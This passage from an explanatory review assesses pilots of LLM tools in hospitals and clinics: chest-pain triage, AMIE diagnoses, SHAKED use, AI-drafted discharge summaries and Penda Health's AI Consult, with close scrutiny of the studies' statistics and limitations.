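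The four test hospitals also supplied the training data, so neither test was strictly external. The results would otherwise be excellent for a model that sees no ECG. For the stored cases, Wang and colleagues do not explain how they kept test patients out of the training data. The test on later patients should avoid that problem, but the model had still learned from these hospitals' patients and their style of record-keeping. Clinicians also typed in the patients' accounts, so the text may reflect what the clinicians already suspected. A hurried nurse in a rural clinic may record much less.

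The dates pose a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues place the live pilot in October to December 2024, but DeepSeek released the base model they name in January 2025. They may have given the wrong dates or the wrong model, or they may have run a later model on the pilot's patients, in which case the accuracy figures would not describe what doctors saw. Until they explain the discrepancy, the 512 cases are much weaker evidence of live performance than they seem.

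The case mix makes the model's warnings look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. About 32% of the live patients had acute coronary syndrome, while Wang and colleagues give 10% to 15% as typical of chest pain in community settings. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 1,000 patients with chest pain would produce these results:

| Share with acute coronary syndrome | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of flags that are correct |
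|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 309 | 52 | 11 | 86% |
| 15% | 145 | 65 | 5 | 69% |
| 10% | 97 | 69 | 3 | 58% |

Even 58% would be useful if a flag only meant an earlier ECG, but it would be less acceptable if a rural clinic sent every flagged patient on a long journey to a hospital. Sensitivity could also be lower there, because large hospitals receive many referred patients whose symptoms may be more typical.

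The reference standard may have helped the model too. Cardiologists made the final diagnosis using ECGs and troponin where appropriate. But unstable angina does not raise troponin, so its diagnosis often depends heavily on the patient's story, which the model had also read.

The doctors' final classification agreed with the model's in 457 cases, or 89%. They had seen its answer by then, so some may have changed their minds to match it. Asking them to record an impression first was a good way to check for this, but Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate those first impressions were.

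The model was right in about 480 cases and wrong in about 32. The doctors disagreed with it in 55 cases, so they overruled a correct answer at least 23 times. Their final accuracy could have been anywhere from 83% (425 cases), if they corrected none of the model's errors, to 96% (489 cases), if they corrected all 32. The model alone was right in 94%. The pilot therefore can't show whether the doctors did better with the tool than without it, or whether their oversight made it safer.

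Doctors gave the model's explanations an average of 4.5 out of 5 for interpretability. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation can be persuasive even when the patient's account is incomplete, so a high rating is weak evidence that the answers were right.

### AMIE's diagnoses

AMIE's accuracy figures cover 98 patients, because two did not have their appointments. Three physicians reviewed each chart eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities contained that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 patients (90%). The match was among the first three possibilities for 73 patients and at the top for 55.

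For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement that no test confirmed, often made by a doctor who had received AMIE's list. If AMIE suggests sinusitis, the doctor reads this and writes "sinusitis" in the chart, and the patient recovers without any tests, AMIE counts as correct even if the cause was something else. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference may be due to chance. Two of the physicians who had set the final diagnoses also judged whether AMIE's lists matched them.

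AMIE's confidence rose as a chat went on but was not related to whether its list of possible diagnoses was right. A clinic therefore could not use that confidence to decide which lists a doctor should check most carefully.

### Treatment plans

AMIE also wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient, but no patient or treating doctor saw it. Three physicians later rated AMIE's plan and the doctor's own plan on five-point scales. Ratings for appropriateness and safety did not differ significantly, but the doctors' plans scored higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

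The doctors had an advantage in this comparison because they could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE may therefore have had good reason to keep more possibilities open, which tends to mean more tests. The study found no significant difference in the appropriateness of the plans, but with 98 patients and a statistical correction for five comparisons, it could easily have missed a real one.

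To keep raters from knowing whose plan they were reading, the researchers used an LLM to put all the plans into the same format and cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length. The raters could still often tell which plan came from the AI. They guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases and made no guess in 16%, so about 70% of their guesses were right. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues cite the 59% figure as evidence that the blinding was robust.

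For SHAKED, expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%, so as many as 1 output in 20 might be inappropriate. Judging only appropriateness can also miss other problems. The AMIE raters found no significant difference in appropriateness, but they did find weaknesses in practicality and cost. An emergency department would also want to know whether SHAKED's suggestions lead to more scans. Doctors could ignore the suggestions, so the 99% figure does not measure how many patients received appropriate treatment.

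TriageMaster-70B recommended whether to admit patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome, but did not plan their treatment. It recommended admission for 38.0% of patients in the live pilot, while the cardiologists who later reviewed the cases recommended it for 43.2%. Fewer admissions would free beds, provided the extra patients sent home were safe to leave.

### Time savings in practice

TriageMaster-70B took an average of 2.2 minutes per case, and the cardiologists who reviewed the same cases afterwards took 3.6 minutes. The claimed 39% time saving is the difference between these two times. But the cardiologists' review was part of the research, not a step in normal triage, so the department did not save that time. Triage may well have become slower, because the emergency doctors formed their own impression and then had an explanation to read. Wang and colleagues planned to compare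 triage times with and without the model and logged the times electronically, but they do not report the comparison.

SHAKED had a better comparison group, a unit that worked without the tool during the same four weeks. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the SHAKED unit, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). A rough calculation from this p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer. A modest time saving from the tool is therefore quite possible, but differences between the two units' patients or staff could also explain the shorter consultations.

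SHAKED's developers have claimed much larger benefits than the pilot found. In July 2026, when the hospital had been using the system for six months, they told Ynetnews that it had cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist consultation by 25 minutes. Admission time and total length of stay are different measures, and the system may have improved since the pilot. But the developers' figures have no comparison group, so the pilot's results deserve more weight.

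In the AMIE study, doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those 60, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store the transcript securely and email it. Some doctors disliked preparing for the same patient twice, once when the transcript came and again before the clinic. When doctors had read the material, they found it helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%.

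These answers suggest that AMIE could make visits more useful, but the study did not show that it saved clinicians' time. A physician also had to watch each chat, so AMIE took up more of doctors' time during the pilot. After 50 chats, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but the main results combine both versions of the system.

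### Why doctors stopped opening SHAKED

Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within shifts, the odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each extra hour worked. Odds are the probability of use divided by the probability of non-use. A doctor with a 70% chance of using the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 39% chance four hours later and a 14% chance after eight.

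Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue, which is a plausible reason for the fall within shifts but doesn't easily explain the fall from the first week to the last. Doctors still started fresh shifts in the fourth week, so their average fatigue should have stayed about the same unless the rota changed or the department became busier. Some doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new.

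Other doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations as for other consultations, so doctors seem to have been choosing their cases. Late in a shift, doctors may also have less to ask because they have already made the main decisions about their remaining patients. In that case, some of the decline would reflect sensible use. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare use early and late in a shift, for new patients only and at similar levels of crowding.

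The decline matters when planning a longer study. If a tool helps only when a doctor opens it, halving its use will cut its effect on the average patient by about half, even if it works equally well each time. A one-week pilot would have missed most of the decline. If fatigue is an important cause, doctors also use the tool least when they may be most likely to make a mistake.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes AI Consult, an LLM tool in Kenyan clinics. Clinicians had to click a button to open an early version of it. Running the tool automatically would get advice to tired doctors who might not open it themselves, but it would also interrupt them more often and might encourage them to accept suggestions without much thought.

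SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, warned at a conference that such reliance on constant help could weaken doctors' ability to make decisions. Tal Shahaf (2026) covered the conference in the Hebrew article *בני אדם טועים יותר*, which the news site ynet published in partnership with the hospital. Shelly's remedy is to leave a gap in the tool's reasoning for the doctor to fill. This might protect doctors' skills, but it would make the tool slower to use, and many doctors in the pilot had already stopped opening it late in their shifts.

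## Studies of AI-drafted discharge summaries

Doctors have to write a discharge summary for every patient who leaves the ward. April Liang, a hospital physician quoted in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, estimates that each one takes 15 to 30 minutes. Several hospitals have therefore tried using LLMs to write the first draft, usually of the hospital course. In blinded comparisons, reviewers rate the AI drafts about as highly overall as doctors' own summaries, though the main worry is omissions.

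### From daily notes to a draft

An AI draft starts from the admission note, which records why the patient came in and what the doctor found, and from the progress notes that doctors write each day. The simplest method is to put all the notes into one prompt and ask an LLM for a summary. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe a slower method that they developed at Stanford, called MedAgentBrief:

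1. The LLM writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. It goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds what matters from each one and tags every new statement with its source.
3. It checks the draft for statements that the notes don't support, and the software turns the tags into links to the notes.

They tested both methods on the records of 30 patients. For each patient, senior doctors chose three facts that a good summary must contain, such as an appointment the following week to remove a small skin cancer. With GPT-4o, the single prompt captured 48% of these facts and MedAgentBrief captured 65%. MedAgentBrief did better with every LLM they tried, but it cost more and took longer.

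### Omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations

Suppose a patient comes in with pneumonia, and a chest scan also shows a small lung nodule. A progress note asks for a repeat scan in three months. An AI draft could get this wrong in three ways:

- An omission leaves out something important. The draft doesn't mention the nodule.
- An inaccuracy misstates something in the record. The draft gives the date of the repeat scan as six months from now.
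- A hallucination has no basis in the record. The draft describes a biopsy that never took place.

Researchers distinguish hallucinations from inaccuracies in different ways, so hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* counts it as a hallucination when an AI summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" instead of "moderate". Others would call this an inaccuracy. The ten physicians in that study reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

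An omission is hard to catch because every sentence in the draft may be correct. A doctor can check the date of the repeat scan by following the link to the source note, but to notice that the nodule is missing, the doctor has to remember it or reread the notes, which is the work the draft was meant to save. A doctor who took over the patient's care yesterday will remember the least about the case, but may also gain the most from a draft, since it can include details the doctor would have missed. Liang recalls a draft that highlighted a patient's anaemia, which mattered to the primary care team although it had little to do with the hospital stay.

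Software can do some of the checking. Grolleau and colleagues had ten LLMs vote on whether a summary contained each key fact. The majority vote agreed well with a panel of seven physicians (kappa 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician on average). However, a doctor has to list the key facts first, so this method can't detect the omission of a fact that the doctor left off the list. Detecting omissions automatically is still a research problem, and *OmitEHR* (2026) is one recent attempt.

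### UCSF's blinded comparison

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared AI drafts with doctors' summaries in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). They chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days and had GPT-4 Turbo write a summary of each from the notes. Twenty-two physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing which came from the AI. Fourteen were hospital physicians, three were primary care physicians and five were from skilled nursing facilities. Two hospital physicians also checked each summary against the full notes and listed its errors.

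The reviewers gave the AI drafts an average of 3.67 out of 5 for overall quality and the doctors' summaries 3.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found the AI drafts more concise and easier to follow, but less comprehensive. The error counts differed more:

| Average errors per summary | AI draft | Doctor's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
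| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap. Doctors hallucinated as often as the LLM, but some of their "hallucinations" were probably true, because a doctor may remember something that nobody wrote down and the reviewers could check the summaries only against the notes.

The reviewers also scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 4 means potential for permanent harm. The average was almost the same for the AI's errors (1.35) and the doctors' (1.34). But the AI drafts contained 60% more errors, and their overall harm score was higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.36. Both overall scores are low, as a 1 means only distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, six in AI drafts and five in doctors' summaries. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

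These were fairly simple stays. Only 6,189 of the 145,501 stays in the database (4%) met the criteria, partly because the researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties or had very long notes. The excluded patients' summaries take the most work, so a draft might help most with them but also go wrong most often.

### How much editing the drafts needed at NYU

The UCSF reviewers read the LLM's text unedited, but in practice a doctor would edit it first. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested this step at New York University (NYU) Langone Health, using 100 stays of four to eight days at the system's three main campuses. Each stay had two versions of the hospital course, the doctor's original and a draft from a tool built into the Epic record system. Ten resident physicians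 edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the record and 3 minutes to edit each text.

The residents' task was to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, which is another word for invented or wrong content. NYU had developed this four-part standard for the study. The main outcome was the share of the text that the residents changed:

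Share edited = (characters inserted, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer version)

Residents changed 31.5% of the average AI draft and 44.8% of the average doctor's text. The AI drafts were longer, at 282 words compared with 226, so the same amount of editing changes a smaller percentage of the text. Residents changed 617 characters per AI draft and 782 per doctor's text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

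The next stage of the study suggests that editors made few changes both because the drafts were good and because they missed mistakes. Eight senior physicians compared the edited versions and found those that began as AI drafts more complete. But when they judged which version had fewer confabulations, they preferred the doctor's in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the researchers did not assess whether the remaining errors could harm patients.

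Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that the residents were reading about unfamiliar patients and had little time. A doctor on the ward would know the patient better but might spend even less time on the draft. NYU has since linked each fact in a draft to its source note, according to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. This should help doctors find invented statements, but it will do little to help them find omissions.

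The technology has also changed since then. The LLMs in the NYU tool could read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software summarised each note, combined the summaries for each day and then summarised the changes between days. This often put events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues say that newer models can read the notes directly, so their study may overstate how often current tools make this kind of mistake.

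### Short drafts leave more out

UCSF found AI drafts less complete than doctors' summaries, while NYU found them more complete after editing. Length probably explains much of the disagreement. NYU's drafts were longer than the doctors' summaries, and the team had spent six weeks refining a prompt that asked for a complete account. UCSF's reviewers found the AI drafts more concise than the doctors' summaries. A Dutch study with even shorter drafts fits the same pattern.

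*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments at the University Medical Centre Groningen. The AI drafts came from Epic's tool, running GPT-4o, and averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the doctors' summaries. Two of eight clinicians rated each pair without knowing the source. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for the AI drafts and 5.0 for the doctors' summaries. The AI drafts scored better on conciseness, and total scores did not differ.

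Some of the AI drafts were poor, which the averages don't show. Twenty of the 292 scored 2 or less for completeness, and ten of those lacked the clinical course, which the tool was supposed to write. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use but only 85.3% of the AI drafts. They both rejected nine AI drafts and none of the doctors' summaries. The tool also failed to produce a draft in six cases, which the researchers excluded.

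The raters found no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they had only the two summaries and not the patient's record. They could notice a claim that made no medical sense or contradicted the other summary, but they could easily miss a plausible invention. The same limitation affects the completeness scores, because the raters could not spot a fact that both summaries had left out.

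### Imperial's five hospitals

Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust with five hospitals in London, tested GPT-4 drafts of the clinical summary and the post-discharge plan. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used records from 52 patients, 43 to develop the prompt and 9 for the final test. Resident physicians had picked the patients from those they had treated.

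The main outcome was whether the reviewing physician would sign the summary. Of the nine test patients' summaries, physicians would sign three as written and five with minor changes, and would refuse to sign one. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 2% to 43%. Only one physician reviewed each case, so the study can't show how often two would have agreed. The paper also doesn't compare the five hospitals, so it provides very little evidence on whether the tool works equally well across them.

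More usefully, the study found gaps in the notes. In three of the nine test cases, the reviewers said they would need to ask the treating team for missing information. Doctors often leave out phone advice from specialists and rarely record that a task is finished. The LLM then has to infer what still needs doing, and the discharge plan may list a test for a GP to arrange that the patient has already had. A better model can't fully solve this when the information is missing from the notes.

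In the trust's first setup, the standard content filter for GPT-4 blocked some clinical notes because it classified their language as violent, and the team had to change the filter's settings.

### The live pilot at Stanford

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief on real discharges from 1 August to 11 October 2025, in a 24-bed unit with 11 hospital physicians. Each night the system, now running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a hospital course for every patient and emailed it to the doctor, who could use it, edit it or ignore it. It produced 1,274 drafts, covering 384 discharges. Doctors used AI text in the final summary for 219 of these discharges (57%).

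Doctors also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. According to the researchers' conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, they judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm even without editing. They rated 11 as potentially causing mild harm, which they mostly considered unlikely, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford's news article gives 21 for mild harm, which must be a mistake because the ratings would then add up to 110.

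epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists simple causes for some of the omissions: events that happened after the overnight draft, test results stored outside the notes, and details that the model didn't recognise as important. A hospital could fix the first by producing a new draft when the doctor starts the discharge, and the second by giving the system access to the results, but the third is harder to fix.

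According to the paper, as quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, doctors could identify the omissions during review. But the researchers learned of these omissions from doctors who had noticed and reported them. The data exclude any that doctors missed, so 25% is better read as a minimum. At UCSF, reviewers who searched the full notes for errors found an average of 1.75 omissions per AI draft. The two studies used different models and patients, but the more thorough search at UCSF probably explains some of the gap.

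### Which drafts the doctors rated

Doctors rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) and 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). Doctors may have left some drafts unused because the quality was poor, so the ratings may make the drafts look better than they were.

If 10% of the used drafts and 30% of the unused ones were potentially harmful, the 100 rated drafts would include about 12 such drafts (0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 30), the same number that Stanford found. But the share among all 384 discharges would be about 19% (0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 30). The 30% is invented, and doctors may have skipped many drafts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having already written the summary. The example shows only that the published figure is compatible with a noticeably higher rate across all discharges.

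The used drafts matter most for patient safety during the pilot, since an ignored draft can't mislead the next doctor. The unused drafts matter more to a hospital considering putting AI text into every summary by default. Doctors also left 60% of the used drafts unrated, which could make the drafts look worse or better than they were. Busy doctors might report only serious problems, or might have no time to report a draft that needed a lot of correction. Stanford could have avoided much of this uncertainty by paying someone to review a random sample of drafts.

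### The antibiotic example

The only draft with a moderate harm rating concerned a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics. It correctly stated that the patient had switched from these to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition.

A GP who reads this draft will probably assume that the tablets are the second half of the treatment and might stop them after a week or two, leaving the patient without protection. If the patient later develops a fever, the GP might think the original treatment has failed. The linked source note might not help, because it could simply confirm the switch.

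The doctor who reported the draft rated it as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk. According to TechTarget, the investigators were judging the clinical directive. That may explain the disagreement, since the instruction to take oral antibiotics was correct. The danger was that the next doctor might make a bad decision later without knowing the reason for the antibiotics. Harm scores for discharge summaries need to cover such decisions too, because the next doctor relies on the summary to make them.

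### Copied text and final letters

*Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a live pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, in which much of the Groningen team also took part. Over nine weeks, 21 residents and 4 physician assistants generated 379 drafts. They copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, close to the 57% at Stanford, but the researchers could identify AI text in only 29.1% of the final letters.

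If both figures cover the same admissions, the software found no match for about half of the copied drafts. Users may have rewritten the text so thoroughly that the software no longer recognised it, in which case the draft may still have saved some effort. They may also have pasted it in and then deleted it, which wasted effort. A hospital could not distinguish these cases by counting only how often staff click "copy".

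### Felt and logged time

At Stanford, more than 65% of doctors felt that the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The savings were much smaller in the record system's logs. Of the seven doctors with data from before the pilot, five spent up to 2.9 minutes less on a typical summary and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. The overall change was not statistically significant. One doctor also took 4.3 days longer to complete summaries after discharge.

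The logged time could not have fallen by 15 minutes, since the published figure before the pilot was only 10.7 minutes per summary. Part of the explanation may be that the logs measured only time spent in the discharge summary. A doctor who spends 10 minutes reading old notes before starting to write may save most of that time without changing the logged figure. This would also fit Liang's estimate of 15 to 30 minutes per summary. But the logs would miss the time doctors spent reading drafts in their email, which would make the tool look faster than it was.

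Another explanation from the researchers is that correcting a draft feels easier than starting from nothing. The burnout scores seem to support this, falling from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual cut-off for burnout. But only ten doctors completed both surveys, two of them had higher scores afterwards, and there was no comparison group. The researchers call the main benefit "cognitive offloading", yet the doctors' ratings of their own mental workload did not change significantly (57.5 before and 52.3 after, out of 100), and three of the ten reported an increase. The burnout result is promising, but it could also reflect a quieter ward or the pleasure of trying something new.

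The Dutch pilot also relied on users' impressions. About 87% (consistent with 20 of 23 people) reported spending less time on documentation. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a better way to measure this time.

Controlled tests have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), Korean emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, and AI help cut the median time per note from 69.5 seconds to 32.0. At that rate, a doctor who discharges 20 patients in a shift would save only about 12 minutes. Emergency notes are also much shorter than summaries of a week on a ward.

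In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 eye doctors wrote documents for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Discharge summaries took 59 seconds less with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more, so the trial does not establish that AI drafts save time. Referral letters took longer with AI.

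### Planned and withdrawn trials

None of these studies randomly assigned real discharges to AI drafts or ordinary writing. Three hospitals or universities have planned to do so.

NYU plans to give its tool to some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them. Small described the plan to Becker's after the editing study came out in August 2025, and NYU does not appear to have published results yet.

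The Mayo Clinic planned a pilot of an LLM tool called CURE (Checker for Unvalidated Response Errors) in three cardiology services. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2024), the researchers would have randomly assigned patients to two groups and given clinicians CURE for only one of them. The main aim was to find out whether a larger, cluster-randomised trial was feasible, and the pilot needed only about one patient a day for three months. The entry now lists the trial as withdrawn, the status for trials that stop before enrolling anyone, and gives no reason.

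*The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries*, from Pavol Jozef Safarik University in Slovakia, describes a planned trial of 786 discharges at two campuses of one hospital. A committee that doesn't know how each summary was written will count it as safe if it contains all the important information and nothing false. The trial was not yet enrolling patients when the registry entry was last available in 2026.

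It is a non-inferiority trial, which means that it asks whether AI-assisted summaries are at most slightly worse than ordinary ones. Here the limit is a drop of 5 percentage points in the share of safe summaries. With 393 discharges in each group, the margin of error for the difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / 393)

Here p is the share of safe summaries in both groups. If p is 90%, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, so the trial could rule out a 5-point drop. If p is 70%, the margin is 6.4 points, and the trial would probably be inconclusive even if the AI-assisted summaries were just as safe. A value that low is a real possibility, since UCSF's reviewers found an average of nearly two errors in each doctor-written summary, and a strict committee might fail many summaries in both groups.

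### After the patient leaves

Discharge summaries are meant to help the next clinician, but none of the completed studies measured whether the receiving doctors read the summaries or acted on them. Nor did any follow patients to see whether AI drafts affected readmissions or medication errors. The closest evidence is from UCSF, where eight of the 22 reviewers worked in primary care or nursing facilities. They found the AI drafts more concise than the doctors' summaries but less comprehensive.

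Ratings from hospital doctors are a poor substitute for the receiving doctor's view. In *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?*, hospital clinicians and GPs judged the same 44 letters, all written by people. The hospital clinicians considered 36 successful and the GPs only 24, and their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.035). In the larger sample, only 27% of letters gave the reasons for changes in medication, and 81% contained unexplained acronyms. An LLM can easily spell out acronyms, as Imperial's prompt asked, but it can explain a change in medication only if someone has recorded the reason.

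A study of readmissions would need far more patients than any pilot so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the readmission rate from 15% to 13.5%, a trial would need about 8,500 patients in each group, or 17,000 in total. At its pilot's discharge rate, the Stanford unit would take almost nine years to enrol that many patients. Twenty similar units could enrol them in about five months.

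Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 before introducing a similar tool from the vendor of its record system. The pilot's results don't show how safe the new tool is, which may select different notes, use a different model and leave out different information. The researchers plan to develop a way of evaluating vendors' tools.

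## How pilots find and handle risks specific to a site

A tool that works well in one clinic can fail in another because the patients, drugs, records or working habits differ. The most detailed public account of a team finding and fixing such problems comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. During patient visits, Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes and decisions for possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), describes how Penda developed the tool. Nearly all of them work at Penda or at OpenAI, which funded the study and makes the model behind AI Consult.

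Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, a non-doctor with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda has used electronic records since 2017 and had already tried rule-based software that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only a small share of cases, while an LLM can comment on any of them.

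### The version clinicians had to ask for

Penda launched version 1 in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a management plan. Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases and scored the responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score one because the notes had too little detail. They found no harmful responses.

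*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a larger review, in which a panel of physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable drug or a missed diagnosis. At that rate, the smaller audit of 99 responses would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.922^99) of finding none, so its clean result was probably not just luck.

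The two groups of reviewers may have had different standards. The panel considered only 37 responses (2.5%) a major concern, and at that rate a sample of 99 would have about an 8% chance of containing none. The panel also read only the longest type of feedback, which clinicians used less than the short summary. A clinic planning such an audit should define "harmful" in writing beforehand and include reviewers who did not help build the tool.

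Clinicians seem to have followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), although they changed their notes because of the tool in only 38% of all cases. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

Some of the model's errors involved local usage and conditions. It read "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although readings run lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff described recommendations for drugs unavailable in Kenya and tests the clinics rarely do. The model had also mistaken a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic.

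The feedback buttons did little to reveal these problems. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up, but clinicians would have no reason to mark down bad advice they didn't recognise.

Uptake was also uneven. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits, while Obong’o and colleagues found that use rose from 4% to 47% over its first eight months. The 60% figure may describe later months. In September 2024, use ranged from 41% of visits at one clinic to 81% at another. Some clinicians asked for advice only when a case seemed complex, so they did not get it for patients whose illness looked simpler than it was.

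### How version 2 works

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 so that it runs in the background of every visit:

1. The clinician types in one of five parts of the record (the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and then moves to another field.
2. The record system sends everything entered so far to the LLM GPT-4o. The prompt describes Penda's clinics and Kenya's disease patterns, summarises the local guidelines and gives examples of when to answer red, yellow or green.
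3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing the decision. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because slower models that reason better might answer after the clinician had moved on.

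### Late advice, looping alerts and slow replies

Penda's developers had first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Tests showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and felt awkward about taking them back. Running the check whenever the clinician left a field solved this but caused a loop of alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field. The software then checked the half-written notes and flagged them as incomplete with another red alert. The engineers fixed the loop by no longer counting that click as a trigger.

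The threshold for each colour depended mostly on the prompt. Penda added examples so that missing vital signs would always produce a red alert, since a clinician can hardly choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Incomplete histories also triggered red alerts, far too often. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking and recording all of them would have changed how the clinics work, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. This kept clinicians from ignoring the alerts, but meant accepting shorter histories than the model recommended.

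Testing also led to the yellow bell and green tick. An early design had only red pop-ups, so it left out many useful but less urgent suggestions. Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Physicians who did not know about AI Consult later rated a sample of visits, and their ratings provide a check on the colours. The table shows the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the tool gave for that part of the visit.

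| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours tracked errors fairly well except for tests, where they were of no use. Even among visits with a green tick, the physicians found a treatment error in a third. Some of these mismatches come from the physicians, who agreed with each other only modestly about what counted as an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

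Other faults appeared only in live use. Penda gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January 2025 and treated the first month as a settling-in period. Staff who observed clinicians in every clinic found that replies arrived late because so many requests were running at once. The engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. A trial with two or three clinicians would probably have missed this fault.

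### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits where AI Consult's last response for any part of the visit was red. It could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool, because AI Consult ran for them in shadow mode with its output hidden. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were having very little effect.

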